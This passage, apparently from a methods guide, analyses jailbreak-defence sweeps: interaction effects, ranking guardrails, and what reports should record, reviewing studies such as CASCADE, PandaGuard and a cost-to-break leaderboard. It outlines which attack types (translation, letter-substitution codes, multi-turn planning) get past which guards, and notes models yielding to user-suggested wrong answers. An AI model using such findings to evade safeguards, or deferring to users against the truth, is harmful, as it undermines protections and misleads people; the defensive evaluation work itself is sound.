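On plain text, the normaliser reduces the odds ratio for noise from 4.75 to 1, a factor of 0.21 (the value for $\beta_{ND}$), so it removes the effect of noise. On translated text, it reduces the odds ratio only from 3.78 to 2.16, a factor of 0.57. The three-way term is the ratio of these factors, 0.57/0.21 = 2.71. This estimate is large, unlike the 2 points on the additive scale, but its interval is so wide that the data are compatible with no three-way interaction.

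The 1.00 for $\beta_D$ describes the normaliser's effect on unchanged text only, so it is not evidence that the normaliser does nothing. In a model with interactions, each lower-order coefficient describes the effect with the other factors set to zero. Coding the factors as −1 and +1 instead makes these coefficients averages over the levels of the other factors.

With item labels, the analyst can also add random effects that let noise affect some items more than others, as $v_{id}$ did for defences in the earlier model.

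### Manipulative prompts in a 2 × 2⁴ design

An, Song and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* to test whether manipulative wording makes models less truthful. The system prompt asked the model either to be accurate or to please the user. The user's message could include any combination of four styles: orders to obey, insults, approval that depended on compliance, and *reality denial*, which tells the model to accept the user's version of the facts. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 prompts for each question. The study used about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

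For each model, they fitted one logistic regression for correct answers and another for accepting a wrong answer the user had suggested, with standard errors clustered by question. The system prompt that favoured pleasing the user lowered accuracy in all six models. The effects of the styles varied more. For example, orders to obey raised accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max but lowered it for the other four.

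Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how an average can hide an interaction. Its coefficient for the effect of reality denial on accepting the wrong answer was only 0.10 and not significant, but the interaction with the system prompt was −0.54 and highly significant. An and colleagues coded the factors as −1 and +1, so turning on reality denial changes the log-odds by twice the relevant sum of coefficients:

$$2(0.10+0.54)=1.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(0.10-0.54)=-0.88$$

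The first figure, for the truthful system prompt, means that the odds of accepting the wrong answer rose by a factor of about 3.6. The second, for the pleasing prompt, means that they fell by more than half. The two effects nearly cancel in the average. Because they have opposite signs, a change of scale can't remove the interaction.

The regression includes the four interactions between the system prompt and the styles, but none of the six between pairs of styles. It therefore can't show whether, for example, insults make reality denial more effective. An and colleagues could test this with their existing data, because they ran every combination.

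### Code generation under 27 prompts

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) crossed three prompt factors with three levels each: output format (free, JSON or XML), persona (none, generic or expert) and urgency (absent, moderate or extreme). They tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five older OpenAI models, producing 22,140 answers.

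Jadhav and colleagues compared each combination of all three factors with an additive prediction. GPT-4o-mini was below the prediction in all eight combinations, by an average of 7.6 points. GPT-4o was 4.2 points below on average, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 were slightly above. They conclude that some model families are vulnerable to combined constraints in ways that can't be detected by testing single constraints.

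They call the difference from the prediction a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the effects of the single factors. What remains is

$$Y_{fpu}-(Y_0+\Delta_f+\Delta_p+\Delta_u)=I_{fp}+I_{fu}+I_{pu}+I_{fpu}$$

where *Y* is the pass rate, $Y_0$ is the rate with the plain prompt and each Δ is the effect of one factor alone. The right side contains the three two-way interactions as well as the three-way one. On GPT-4o, for example, the published percentages imply that JSON and the generic persona together solved 123 problems when their separate effects predicted 126. This shortfall of three involves only two factors, yet it is part of the supposed three-way term for every combination that contains both.

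The plain prompt also has a large influence on the results. Each Δ is measured from $Y_0$, so the left side equals

$$Y_{fpu}-Y_f-Y_p-Y_u+2Y_0$$

and a baseline that is one point too low makes all eight terms two points too negative. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, compared with an average of 78.1% over all nine prompts without a required format. If its baseline had been four points higher, the average term would have been +0.4 instead of −7.6. GPT-4o also had a relatively low baseline, while the two GPT-4.1 models did not. The eight negative results for GPT-4o-mini are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent findings would be.

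The largest reported shortfall, 12.2 points, came from combining JSON with the expert persona and moderate urgency. This combination lost the gains that some of the constraints brought separately, but GPT-4o-mini still solved 73.2% of the problems, only one problem fewer than with the plain prompt.

Jadhav and colleagues used McNemar's test on selected pairs of prompts, such as the best single constraint against the worst triple (p = 0.004). Choosing the extremes favours a significant result, and the comparison doesn't test the interaction. A direct test would calculate the contrast for each problem, as with $d_i$ above. They left o3-mini out of this analysis because of a ceiling effect. Its baseline was 59.8% and each factor alone added 20 to 30 points, so the additive prediction would have been at least about 120%.

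*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) studied how adjectives in a prompt change a model's answers. It defined a suitable measure for interactions, the effect of one adjective when another is always present, but its discussion of interactions relies heavily on correlations between the adjectives' effects across questions. These correlations are less direct evidence, because two adjectives' effects can be correlated when both help with the same questions, even if the effects simply add when both adjectives are in the prompt.

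### Predicting triples from singles and pairs

If interactions among three or more transforms are small, a sweep could test single transforms and pairs and predict the results for larger combinations. *TestifAI* tried this on four image tasks and one text task, in which an old model, RoBERTa, judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The text transforms included synonyms and typos.

The simplest way to predict accuracy under several changes at once is to assume their effects are independent. If a model answers correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes, its predicted accuracy under all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. This is the Bliss model again, without a correction for errors on unchanged inputs. When the results for pairs of changes don't fit the independence assumption, TestifAI trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees,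 on the results for single changes and pairs.

Three changes at six levels each, including "off", give 216 combinations. TestifAI measured 91 and predicted the other 125 with a random forest. The paper reports an aggregate error below 7% and says that more than 90% of the errors were within 10 points. The 90% figure includes the measured combinations, which the random forest was trained on. If all 91 of those were within 10 points, the figure implies only that at least about 83% of the predicted ones were too. In the region with the strongest changes, where every combination was predicted, the error in the average reached 10.9 points.

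The predictions also benefited from measured results for triples, which they were meant to replace, because the researchers used those results to choose the random forest's settings. They acknowledge that the method may fail when an effect appears only with three or more changes, and recommend measuring some triples if this seems likely.

A sweep with 12 transforms in a fixed order has 79 conditions covering the unchanged text, single transforms and pairs, and another 220 covering triples. A model trained on the 79 could help choose which triples to test first. Its predictions would be a poor substitute for testing the triples when searching for the worst case, because an error of 10 points is larger than many of the differences between defences, and because TestifAI's experiments didn't include harmful requests or defences.

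## Ranking defences from a sweep

A sweep gives each defence a column of success rates, one for each transform. To rank the defences, an analyst has to reduce each column to a single number, and different reasonable rules put different defences first.

### Rules for combining the cells

The table applies six rules to the four harmful rows of the invented grid. Lower is better everywhere except in the last row.

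| Rule (invented data) | Spelling normaliser | Paraphraser | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four rows | 12.5% | 13.25% | Normaliser |
| Mean without the unchanged text | 15.0% | 14.3% | Paraphraser |
| Weighted mean, half the weight on the composed row | 17.0% | 13.8% | Paraphraser |
| Worst row | 26% | 15% | Paraphraser |
| Union over the four rows | 26% to 50% | 15% to 53% | Unknown |
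| Average relative reduction | 29.2% | −0.2% | Normaliser |

Most of these rules correspond to a type of attacker. The mean is the success rate of an attacker who picks a row at random for each request, and a weighted mean is that of one who prefers certain rows. The worst row fits an attacker who knows which transform works best and always uses it. *Union coverage*, the share of items on which at least one tested variant succeeds, fits an attacker who tries all four versions of every request.

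The totals in the grid give only a range for each defence's union. The normaliser lets through 52 items in the composed row, so its union is at least 52, and it could be as high as 100 if no item succeeds in two rows. The ranges for the two defences overlap so much that we would need the item labels to tell which is better.

The average relative reduction doesn't correspond to any obvious attacker. With $p_{a0}$ for the success rate of attack *a* without a defence, $p_{ad}$ for its rate under defence *d*, and *A* attacks in total, it is

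$$R_d=\frac{1}{A}\sum_a\frac{p_{a0}-p_{ad}}{p_{a0}}=1-\frac{1}{A}\sum_a\frac{p_{ad}}{p_{a0}}$$

As the right-hand side shows, this is a weighted mean that gives the most weight to attacks that rarely work without a defence. In the grid, one success on unchanged text counts eight times as much as one on composed text, because the undefended model lets through 10 unchanged requests and 80 composed ones. The paraphraser doubles the 10 to 20, which scores −100% and cancels its gains in the other rows. Without the unchanged row, the normaliser scores 38.9% and the paraphraser 33.1%. Luo and Han use this measure in CASCADE. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research that introduces the Security Cube framework, defines its "defense success rate" by the same ratio.

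### Near-copies and weights

A plain mean also depends on how many versions of each transform the designer happened to include. If the designer adds two more kinds of misspelling that give the same results as the first, the mean falls to 10.0% for the normaliser and rises to 13.5% for the paraphraser, so the normaliser's lead grows from 0.75 to 3.5 points. If the designer instead adds two near-copies of the composed transform, the paraphraser leads with a mean of 13.8%, against 17.0% for the normaliser.

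This is a real risk because attacks that are easy to write tend to come in many versions. One remedy is to average within each family of transforms first and then across families. The three kinds of misspelling then count as one row, which restores the original means. The designer still has to decide what counts as a family, and it is best to do this before seeing the results because the choice can change the means. If the composed transform goes into the translation family instead of having its own, the means become 10.0% and 12.8%.

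Weights can also come from a threat model, a description of who is likely to attack and how. If the other three rows share the remaining weight equally, the paraphraser has the lower mean whenever composed requests make up more than about 30% of attacks. An operator who doesn't know the exact share may well know whether it is above or below 30%. Past traffic can help estimate the share, but attackers who learn that a composed transform works will send more composed requests.

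Near-copies of a row affect the worst-row rate less, since an exact copy leaves the maximum unchanged. But every extra row is another chance for sampling error to produce a high rate, so two defences should be tested on the same rows before their maxima are compared.

### How certain is a rank?

The simplest way to measure the uncertainty of a ranking is to resample whole items, as described earlier for the difference between two defences, then recalculate the chosen summary for every defence and record the ranks in each new sample. If we treat the grid's cells as independent, the normaliser would have the lower mean in about two thirds of the samples, which is weak support for ranking it first. The paraphraser's worst row would be better than the normaliser's in about 99% of the samples.

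A *confidence set for a rank* lists the ranks that the data can't rule out. The analyst compares every pair of defences on the chosen summary, with a correction for multiple comparisons. A defence's best possible rank is one plus the number of defences that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of defences minus the number that are significantly worse. On the mean, the undefended condition is clearly third in the grid, but the normaliser and the paraphraser could each be first or second, so a strict ranking from one to three would overstate the evidence.

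Machine-learning papers often use a different approach. The *Friedman test* ranks the defences within each row, averages the ranks, and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. In the grid, the average ranks are 1.5 for the normaliser, 1.9 for the paraphraser and 2.6 for no defence, and the p-value is 0.22. The *Nemenyi test* then compares pairs. For *k* defences and *A* attacks, two average ranks differ significantly if the gap is at least

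$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6A}}$$

where *q* comes from a table and is 2.34 for three defences at the 5% level. With four rows the critical difference is 1.66 ranks, more than any gap in the grid.

So these tests don't even show that the defences help, although both let through far fewer attempts than the undefended model. This is because the tests treat each row as one observation and ignore the 200 items behind it. Larger studies have the same problem. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews guardrails, which are external components that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal states, and tests 13 guardrail configurations against nine attacks. The average ranks of two configurations would have to differ by about six places for the Nemenyi test to find a significant difference between them.

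Treating the rows as observations also assumes that the attacks are a random sample from some population, which they rarely are. Researchers choose attacks because they are well known, have public code or represent a category, so it's unclear what population the p-value refers to. Near-copies of an attack can also make the p-value too small. If every row of the grid is included three times, the Friedman p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.011 with no new data. Resampling items avoids this problem by treating the attacks as fixed. Its conclusions cover only those attacks, but a sweep usually can't support broader ones.

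### Refusals, cost and dominance

Operators care about more than the success rate. One defence *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The defences that no other defence dominates form the Pareto front, mentioned earlier as a goal for guided search.

In the grid, the normaliser dominates the paraphraser on mean success rate and benign refusals, since it refuses 3% of benign requests and the paraphraser refuses 8%. If the worst row's success rate replaces the mean, neither dominates the other. The undefended model is on the Pareto front in both cases because it refuses the fewest benign requests.

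Choosing among the defences on the front requires judging how much harm each kind of failure does. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and every attacker uses the composed transform. For every 1,000 requests, the paraphraser stops 0.11 more attacks than the normaliser on average and wrongly refuses about 50 more benign requests. The paraphraser is the better choice only if one successful attack does more harm than about 450 wrongful refusals. That seems easy to accept for requests about dangerous weapons, but not for mildly rude jokes.

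### From 19 attacks to three recommendations

Luo and Han designed CASCADE to recommend combinations of defences, which to their knowledge nobody had compared systematically before. The selection has four steps:

1. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five. Two of these add optimised strings to the request, one forbids the usual refusal phrases, one hides the request among other tasks, and one uses a language model to rewrite it.
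2. They measured how much each defence, alone or combined with others at the same point in the pipeline, lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. From each group of similar size, they kept the four that did the least damage.
3. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and picked the best options at each point in the pipeline for security, utility or memory.
4. They combined the chosen options across the pipeline and repeated the checks on utility and attack success.

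The second step removed four of the 15 defences, including SmoothLLM, before they were tested against any attack. The paper therefore can't show how well those four protect a model.

The final recommendations depend on the operator's priority. When a combination has several guards at one point, any one of them can reject the request or answer.

| Priority | Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Change in utility | Size of the added models | Added delay |
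|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a self-reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
| Utility | The same two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Efficiency | Two input guards, one of them different | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

All three options include Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. The efficiency option adds WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, and the other two add a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI.

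Luo and Han publish the same four measures for 15 configurations, enough to work out the Pareto front. On attack reduction and utility alone, seven of the 15 are on the front. These include the configurations recommended for security and utility, but not the one recommended for efficiency, which the utility recommendation beats on both measures. When memory and delay are included, all 15 are on the front, so it doesn't rule any out. With more measures, a defence is more likely to be best at something, and the operator has to rely on explicit limits or weights.

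The averages also hide weak cells. The efficiency combination stops every request from two of the attacks, but the rewriting attack succeeds on 57 of 100 requests against GPT-3.5 and 43 against Vicuna, with up to 80 attempts per request. The highest attack success rate in any cell is 20% for the utility combination and 7% for the security one. An operator who cares about the worst case should probably rule out the efficiency combination, despite its average of 86.7%.

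Small differences between the top-ranked combinations could easily be due to chance. Luo and Han's security recommendation had an average reduction of 97.4%. Two other combinations reached 97.9% and 98.2%, but lowered utility by over 14%. Across ten cells, the recommended combination had 25 successes out of 1,000, compared with 20 and 18 for the other two. Luo and Han's choice therefore seems sensible, since it loses much less utility.

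### How far the recommendations hold

Selecting attacks by their success on undefended models favours those that beat the models' own safety training. An attack that does poorly there may still be good at getting past a particular guard. Luo and Han acknowledge this, but argue that choosing attacks to suit particular defences would bias the comparison in another way, and that running every attack against every defence would take too many resources.

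As a result, no translation attack reached the defence tests. The one they tried succeeded on 95 to 100 of 100 requests against Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but on none against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so its average was too low. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. In their tests, an earlier version of Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests in a Bengali set, and WildGuard let through 80% of them when screening the input. These guards are closely related to the two in the efficiency combination. By contrast, Prompt Guard stopped every translated request in the grid of Zhang and colleagues. The language, the wording and the version of the guard could all explain the difference, so an operator with users in many languages should test translation attacks separately.

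Optimising one point in the pipeline at a time makes the search feasible but can miss good combinations. Luo and Han note that it finds the best overall pipeline only if the stages don't affect each other, and their results show that they do. Adding the self-reminder to the two input guards of the utility option raises the average reduction from 82.3% to 85.6%, but adding it to two output guards leaves the figure at 83.7%. As with the order effect described earlier, a component's value depends on the other components, so a defence that looks weak alone may still belong in the best combination.

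Some of the published results for combined defences are also hard to explain. The two input guards alone stop every request from one of the optimised-string attacks, but when the utility option's output guards are added, three of 100 requests succeed on each model. An extra guard can only block more, so something else probably differed between the runs. The effect on the averages is small, but it is a reason not to give much weight to a difference of a point or two.

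The check on newer models tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning turned off, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Only 13.5% of these requests overlapped with the original set. The table adds up the successes of the five attacks, so each count is out of 1,000.

| Combination | GPT-5.4-mini: average reduction | GPT-5.4-mini: successes | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: average reduction | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: successes |
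|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 281 | – | 765 |
| Security | 100% | 0 | 96.3% | 33 |
| Utility | 92.3% | 3 | 96.1% | 38 |
| Efficiency | 90.4% | 44 | 84.8% | 142 |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the utility and efficiency combinations look almost equal by average reduction, although the first allows 3 successes and the second 44. Small denominators cause this. One of the optimised-string attacks succeeds on only four of 200 requests without a defence, so a single success against the utility combination counts as a 75% reduction for that attack and takes five points off the average. The rewriting attack succeeds on 104 requests without a defence, so its 43 successes against the efficiency combination lower the average by only about eight points. Dividing total successes with the defence by total successes without it gives reductions of 98.9% for the utility combination and 84.3% for the efficiency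 combination, which describe the counts much better.

Relative reductions are almost meaningless when the baseline is near zero. This problem will probably grow, since attacks on the most advanced commercial models hardly ever succeeded in Luo and Han's pilot runs. Reporting the raw counts next to the ratio takes no extra work.

The same check shows that the utility ranking depends on the measure. The efficiency combination lowered the quality rating of ordinary answers the most, by 6.3% and 10.1% on the two models. But it wrongly rejected only 1.2% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the other combinations rejected 7% to 8%. An operator who worries mainly about wrongful refusals would reverse the ranking.

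The check is good evidence that all three combinations still block most of these attacks on newer models, but it isn't evidence that they are the best ones for those models, because Luo and Han didn't run the alternatives on them.

### Is any defence best everywhere?

No defence was best overall in the large comparisons. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built PandaGuard, tested nine of its 12 defences on 49 models and found that none was best on all dimensions. Adding a defence typically cut attack success by a third to a half. Some defences used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and some lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, kept answers useful but gave weaker protection. Paraphrasing was a reasonable compromise between protection, token use and answer quality.

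Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two older open models. Their leaderboard, which is based on one of those models, combines five measures: attack success, the share of attacks that a guardrail fails to flag, delay, memory use and wrongful refusals. They rescale each measure so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst 0, then average the five. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, had the lowest average attack success when it screened inputs (13.5%, compared with 23.7% without a guardrail), but it ranked last of 13, mainly because of its delay and memory use.

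This ranking depends heavily on which measures the score includes. If it included only attack success and wrongful refusals, the version of GuardReasoner that screens outputs would move from eleventh place to first. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other guardrails in the table. Adding one very slow guardrail would push the other guardrails' delay scores towards 1, so delay would hardly affect the ranking.

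A single attack can also determine a guardrail's rank. SmoothLLM had the highest average attack success of the 13, at 30.3%, which is worse than no guardrail. One attack, spread over several messages, succeeded 22.7% of the time without a guardrail and 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM. If that attack were excluded, SmoothLLM would be slightly better than no guardrail. Such a large jump in one cell needs an explanation before anyone uses it to rank a defence.

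Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks and five defences with Security Cube, which separately measures a defence's effect on attack success, its effect on normal tasks and its overhead. They report that results from several measures often contradict conclusions drawn from attack success alone, and they consider the balance between strong protection and efficient service unresolved. They also warn that a defence could look robust by always giving safe but useless answers.

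Individual cells of the sweep help explain why no defence is best overall. In Luo and Han's tests, Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped every request from two of the five attacks but almost none from the rewriting attack. Its average reduction was 54.0%, with a 0.8% loss of utility. When WildGuard screened the input, the average reduction was 79.9% and the utility loss was 9.6%. The better choice for an operator depends on the attacks they expect and how much utility they can give up.

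### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to ranking defences this way is that results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who studies it and changes tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection, arguing that stronger adaptive attacks can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

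The worst-row rates of 26% and 15% in the invented grid are therefore only lower bounds, and the true rates could be in the opposite order. Someone who knows that the operator uses a paraphraser might find a framing that survives rewording and succeeds half the time, which would make the paraphraser the worse defence.

Wang and colleagues found a wide gap between attacks on the same defence. With the input version of GuardReasoner in place, eight of their nine attacks succeeded on fewer than 4% of requests on average. The ninth, X-Teaming, succeeded on 92%, practically the same as without a guardrail. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan a conversation and revise it as the target responds. Adapting to the target was probably not the only reason it succeeded, because two other attacks that revise their prompts succeeded on only 3% and 1%. X-Teaming also spreads the request over several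 messages, which those two don't.

I think the right reply is to limit what the ranking is for.

A sweep can reject a defence but can't certify one. An operator who will accept a success rate of at most 15% in any row can rule out the normaliser, because its lower bound of 26% is above that limit. Adaptive testing takes much more skilled work than a sweep, so it makes sense to use it only on the defences that remain.

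Sweeps also catch regressions well when a team repeats them after every update. A fixed set of attacks is an advantage here because changing the set would make the runs hard to compare.

### Cost to break

Another way to rank defences is by how much an attacker has to spend before an attack works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of four models this way. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They call an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding one with the toolkit.

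For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for the cyber domain alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Those two models tie for first place because a lower limit on each cost doesn't show which is higher.

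Unlike a success rate, a dollar cost takes the attacker's effort into account, and it can still separate systems when most individual attempts fail. But the cost depends on the attacker's toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed a low-effort attacker in its headline figures. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The dollar figures are best read as a measure of how hard an attack is to find with these tools.

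The leaderboard ranks each model together with all its safeguards, including refusal training, filters and monitors, so it can't show which component blocked the attacks. To rank defences by the effort needed to break them, a team would have to keep the model fixed and run the same search against each defence separately. It would also have to repeat each search several times, because one lucky early find could make a good defence look easy to break.

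## What a sweep report should contain

A reader can check a success rate only if the report explains how the experimenter produced it, and few public reports do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on AI models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

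### One row per response

A sweep needs a table with one row for every response, because all the other tables can be calculated from it. This is what a row might look like:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Item | 017 |
| Transforms, in order, with parameters | Translation (French), then character noise (level 2) |
| Defences, in order | Spelling normaliser, version 1.2 |
| Model | Exact version, provider, system prompt, temperature, length limit |
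| Seeds | 7 for the noise; none available for the model |
| Attempt | 1 of 1 |
| Text after the transforms, and after the defence | Two hashes, with the full texts in a restricted file |
| Status of the call | Completed |
| Response | In the restricted file |
| Judge and label | Judge version 3, success |

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a reader can confirm that two defences received the same request without seeing it.

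The provider belongs in the row because companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. *Best Practice* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record the provider, model version, settings and exact version of the test code. It also recommends keeping full logs of both the model and the judge, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. Without that label, a trial run with a broken transform can easily end up in the results.

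*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a ready-made format with one file per run and an optional companion file for individual prompts, responses and scores. The format records unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults. Accepted records can't be changed, so corrections are added separately. The paper illustrates why settings matter with LLaMA 65B, an older model that had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because testers used different evaluation software.

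The judge's label should be stored separately from the response, so that a second judge can add another label later. A public database run by Stanford University does this for the JailbreakBench of Chao and colleagues, and also keeps the main judge's decisions separate from those of earlier judges. If an attack produces several responses per item, the table also has to show which of them each judge scored. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the original account of their experiment doesn't fully specify this.

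### Analyses that need the rows

Many reports keep only the total for each cell. The invented grid is an example, and the table shows how much its totals reveal, including three ranges from earlier sections:

| Analysis | What it needs | What the totals allow (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test of the two defences on composed text | Both labels for each item | A p-value anywhere from below 0.00001 to 0.015 |
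| Union coverage with the normaliser | Each item's labels in all four rows | 26% to 50% |
| Paired standard error of the interaction between noise and translation | Four labels for each item | 2.1 to 7.7 points |
| Removing 10 faulty items from the composed row with the normaliser | Item identifiers | A new rate of 22.1% to 27.4% |
| Applying a better judge | The responses | Nothing |
| Checking that both transforms persisted | The final texts | Nothing |

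Researchers may need to remove faulty items years later, such as the harmless requests that Chouldechova and colleagues found. If they kept the rows, they can drop those requests and recalculate the results in minutes instead of running the experiment again.

### Missing outcomes

Some requests never produce an answer that a judge can label. How the analyst counts them can change the result.

- **Failed calls.** A timeout or network error is not evidence about safety. The experimenter should send the same text again and keep both rows. Only failed calls should be repeated, because repeating refusals would give the attack extra attempts.
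- **Blocked requests.** If the defence under test blocks a request, the attack has failed. If the provider's own filter blocks it, the attack has failed against the whole system, but the defence deserves no credit. The same filter may also be active in the "no defence" column, so the row should name the component that blocked the request.
- **Truncated answers.** An answer that reaches the length limit may stop before the harmful part. Some languages and encodings use more tokens for the same content, so a low limit can make these transforms look weaker. The best remedy is to run these requests again with a higher limit.

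Suppose 40 of the 170 failures in the composed row with the paraphraser were missing outcomes. The paraphraser calls a second model, which causes 24 timeouts. The provider's filter blocks another 10 requests, and 6 answers are truncated.

| Treatment (invented data) | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 40 as failures | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Drop the timeouts | 30 of 176 | 17% |
| Drop all 40 | 30 of 160 | 18.75% |
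| Count the blocked requests as failures and the other 30 as successes | 60 of 200 | 30% |

The first and last rates are the lowest and highest that the missing outcomes allow. The normaliser's 26% lies between them, so even for these 200 items we couldn't be sure that the paraphraser did better. If few outcomes are missing, the range is narrow and how we treat them hardly matters. Reporting the number missing in each cell lets readers judge whether it does.

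The report should also state how unclear verdicts are counted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* dataset, in the same Stanford database, covers 113 composed attacks on six older models and drops unclear or empty verdicts. The judge's explanations suggest that "unclear" includes answers that only repeat the request, which most researchers would count as failures. Dropping them raises the success rate. For example, if 3 of 50 answers were successes and 31 only repeated the request, the rate would be 6% with the repetitions counted as failures and 16% with them dropped.

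### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

Most attacks have settings, and papers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two further numbers. The *variant sensitivity measure* (VSM) shows how far the best variant is above the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

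It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The other number is union coverage, the share of items on which at least one variant succeeds.

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, a language model rewrites the request in response to the target's answers. For PAIR, they combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Bijection learning uses examples to teach the target a code that replaces letters, then sends the request in that code. For bijection learning, they combined six levels of replacement with six different numbers of examples. All the target models are small, and two date from before 2025.

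| Attack and target | Variants | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

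Their basic point is sound. A defender who sees only the 17% for Llama 3.1 wouldn't know that 43 of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. But both new numbers are easy to misread.

Union coverage rises with the number of variants, even when the variants are equivalent. If 36 identical variants each had an independent 15.9% chance of success on each request, together they would cover 99.8% of requests. Mistral's 100% coverage is therefore not evidence that the settings work on different requests.

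The same problem affects PAIR. Maple and colleagues interpret a union well above the best single rate as a sign that the variants complement each other. With three rounds on Mistral, the templates succeed on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If these successes were unrelated, the union would be

$$1-0.47\times0.45\times0.31=93.4\%$$

The actual figure is 88%, so the templates overlap slightly more than they would by chance. Running the best template three times might have covered just as many requests. Maple and colleagues didn't report this comparison, which applies the resampling control from earlier sections to a template.

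The VSM depends on which variants the researcher lists, because adding variants that don't work lowers the mean. Chance also pushes the VSM above zero, even when all variants work equally well. If 36 variants all had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score about 28.5% on 100 requests with independent errors, for a VSM of about 0.3.

The results for bijection learning have a more specific problem. Maple and colleagues define one of the settings as the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged, with values from 0 to 26. At 26, the code changes nothing, and the model receives the request in plain English after some examples of a "code" that is also plain English. The best result on all three models comes from this setting. Recalculating the Mistral figures for different sets of variants shows how much it matters:

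| Settings included | Number | Best | Mean | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 |
| Codes that leave at least 18 letters unchanged | 12 | 81% | 40.1% | 0.51 |
| No letters replaced | 6 | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| At least some letters replaced | 30 | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 |

The 81% is therefore close to a success rate for untransformed requests, and the six settings without replacement together cover 95% of requests. On Qwen3-0.6B, no setting that replaced letters succeeded on more than 4% of requests. The code seems to weaken the attack on these models, perhaps because they are too small to read it. Maple and colleagues don't report results for the unchanged requests alone, so we can't tell whether the examples help.

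Union coverage and the VSM are still worth including if the report also gives the rate for each variant, as Maple and colleagues recommend. Union coverage is most informative when plotted against the number of attempts, alongside the curve for repeating the unchanged request. The VSM is useful for detecting when an average hides a strong variant. In the invented grid, it is 0.52 for the normaliser and 0.12 for the paraphraser, which correctly points to the normaliser's weak composed row.

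### A minimum report

The following entries would let a reader interpret most sweep tables. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented grid.

| Entry | Invented grid |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker who sends one message, can use the listed transforms and doesn't adapt to the defence |
| Cells run | Four text conditions × three defence settings on one model, with 200 harmful items; 200 benign requests per defence setting; no cells left out |
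| Query budget | One response per item in each cell |
| Missing outcomes | None |
| Judge error by condition | Not measured |
| Intervals (95%, Wilson) | Composed text: 20.4% to 32.5% with the normaliser, 10.7% to 20.6% with the paraphraser; other cells in a full table |
| Family of tests | 12 unpaired comparisons between defence settings, corrected with Holm's method; four significant |
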